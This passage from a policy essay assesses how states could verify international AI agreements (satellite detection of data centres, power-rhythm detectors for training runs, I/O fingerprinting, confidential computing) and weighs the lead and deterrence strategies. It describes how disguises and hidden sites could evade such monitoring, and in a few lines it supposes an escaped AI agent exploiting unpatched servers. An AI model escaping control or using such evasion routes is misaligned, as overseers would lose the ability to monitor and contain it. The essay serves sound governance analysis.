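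These are expert judgements, not results from trials. The condition in the first two rows is close to the relative-gains problem. Inspectors can confirm that a shipment arrived but can do little about how the recipient later uses its new strength. Harack and colleagues expect only marginal improvement there.

To check compliance with rules on data centres, inspectors would first have to find the sites. Satellites can do this without anyone's permission. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably show sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since one with 1,000 chips has cooling like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

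A state that is trying to hide can do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though 100,000 would be hard to conceal. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s would take about four years to repeat Grok 4's training run, and 100,000 would take 145 days.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New chips are easier to trace because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones.

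Once inspectors know about a site, they can look for signs of AI training in its power use. Chips training a large model compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, it caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the best disguise they found, it caught at least 87 per cent of runs over a day. In small tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

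A power meter reveals little beyond the rhythm of the work. But Kimpson and colleagues have not tested the detector on a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can set it off. They estimate a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each site per day, so inspectors watching 500 sites could expect one about every two days. The simulations also treat a few small training jobs as normal background, so Estmark might retrain an existing model for attacks without the meter showing anything unusual.

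Inspectors need data from inside a site to know what it has computed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes equipment on a data centre's link to the outside world that would compute short, time-stamped codes from all traffic. The codes don't reveal the data, but inspectors can use them to check whether a file the owner later produces is the original. They could then rerun some of the work in a neutral data centre and see whether the results match.

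Chips could also keep records themselves, and some already have security features that would help. But a government may not trust a chip that its rival designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, which Nvidia denied. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They think separate monitoring devices might take only months to build and install, whereas new features inside chips would take years.

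Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more guarded about both, expecting that states could get round them until researchers have made substantial progress. They also propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, which need little new technology but whose effectiveness is unclear. The hope is that one method will catch what another misses. If three independent methods each missed a violation 30 per cent of the time, all three would miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because a government that is good at silencing its engineers may also be good at disguising its buildings.

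The hardware itself might partly enforce the limits on lent chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss restricting how fast chips can exchange data. Training a large model usually needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, while running one needs far fewer, so Norland could lend chips in small groups with slow links between the groups. This would stop working if engineers learned to train large models efficiently across scattered sites, which Harack and colleagues assume they will.

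Engineers have shown that they can test a model without seeing its secrets. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined showed how organisations can inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. One technology that makes this possible is confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that keeps a calculation secret while it runs. The tester needs secrecy too, because a developer who knows the test questions can train a model to pass.

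Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models today, but he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. For rivals' most valuable secrets, he suggests a stronger version with a neutral data centre, which nobody has built.

### The case for keeping the lead

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argues against relying on Chinese promises about AI because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). He thinks relying on them would let China win the contest.

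If Sacks means a promise to slow down, his objection holds for now. A slowdown would mean regulating what data centres compute. Harack and colleagues also consider such regulation unverifiable today, but they expect a few years of serious work to change that. In November, a group of Chinese and Western researchers argued in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) that verification could widen the scope for cooperation. Sacks's objection has little force against patches, which protect the sender's networks whether or not the other side can be trusted.

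A better argument for a lead is that it gives the leader time to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with twice the lead can maintain twice the level of safety, up to the maximum. If Norland shares its defence and Estmark catches up, Norland may have to skip precautions it could otherwise have taken.

That argument depends on the model's assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If a system can also escape from the country that is behind, Norland can use its lead to be careful at home while the bigger risk grows in Estmark.

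Brundage and Werner doubt that a lead can last. They argue that powerful AI mainly requires computing power and skilled researchers. China has the researchers, and in their view Washington can only delay Chinese access to computing power. They also fear that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might neglect safety or move sooner against Taiwan. An advocate of the lead can reply that a delay is worth having if it covers the most dangerous years, and Brundage and Werner don't really refute that. They want the United States to keep competing hard while cooperating on shared risks.

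Many people in the industry want to compete with China on AI and also cooperate with it on safety. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China and say the United States must protect its lead, but that both have called for cooperation with China on safety. These positions are compatible as long as cooperation means sharing things like patches and warnings, which give away very little of a lead.

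### The case for deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe an arrangement that relies on threats instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that if a state came close to building superintelligence, its alarmed rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

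Deterrence is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other or give each other anything. The same fear of a rival's gains that makes sharing so difficult keeps everyone in check. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't oppose all cooperation, and they think the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

But a government that relies on sabotage has a strong reason to withhold a defence. In the earlier example, Norland had 64 ways into Estmark's systems, and sharing its model could close all of them. Norland would then find it much harder to disrupt a training run in Estmark. Reagan's missile shield raised the same problem, since a state that is safe from retaliation is harder to deter.

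Sabotage also requires knowing when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that governments may misjudge how close a rival is, partly because a breakthrough in algorithms is hard to see from outside. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that Estmark is making a dash. Norland's spies would notice a real dash 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of their alarms would be real, so if Norland attacked after every alarm, about two attacks in three would hit Estmark when it was not making a dash, and some of those could start a war.

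Deterrence is hard to combine with keeping a lead, because under this strategy a state that pulls far ahead gives its rivals a reason to sabotage it. Deterrence also works only on governments. Once the agent has escaped, Norland's threats against Estmark won't stop the agent from using Estmark's unpatched servers.
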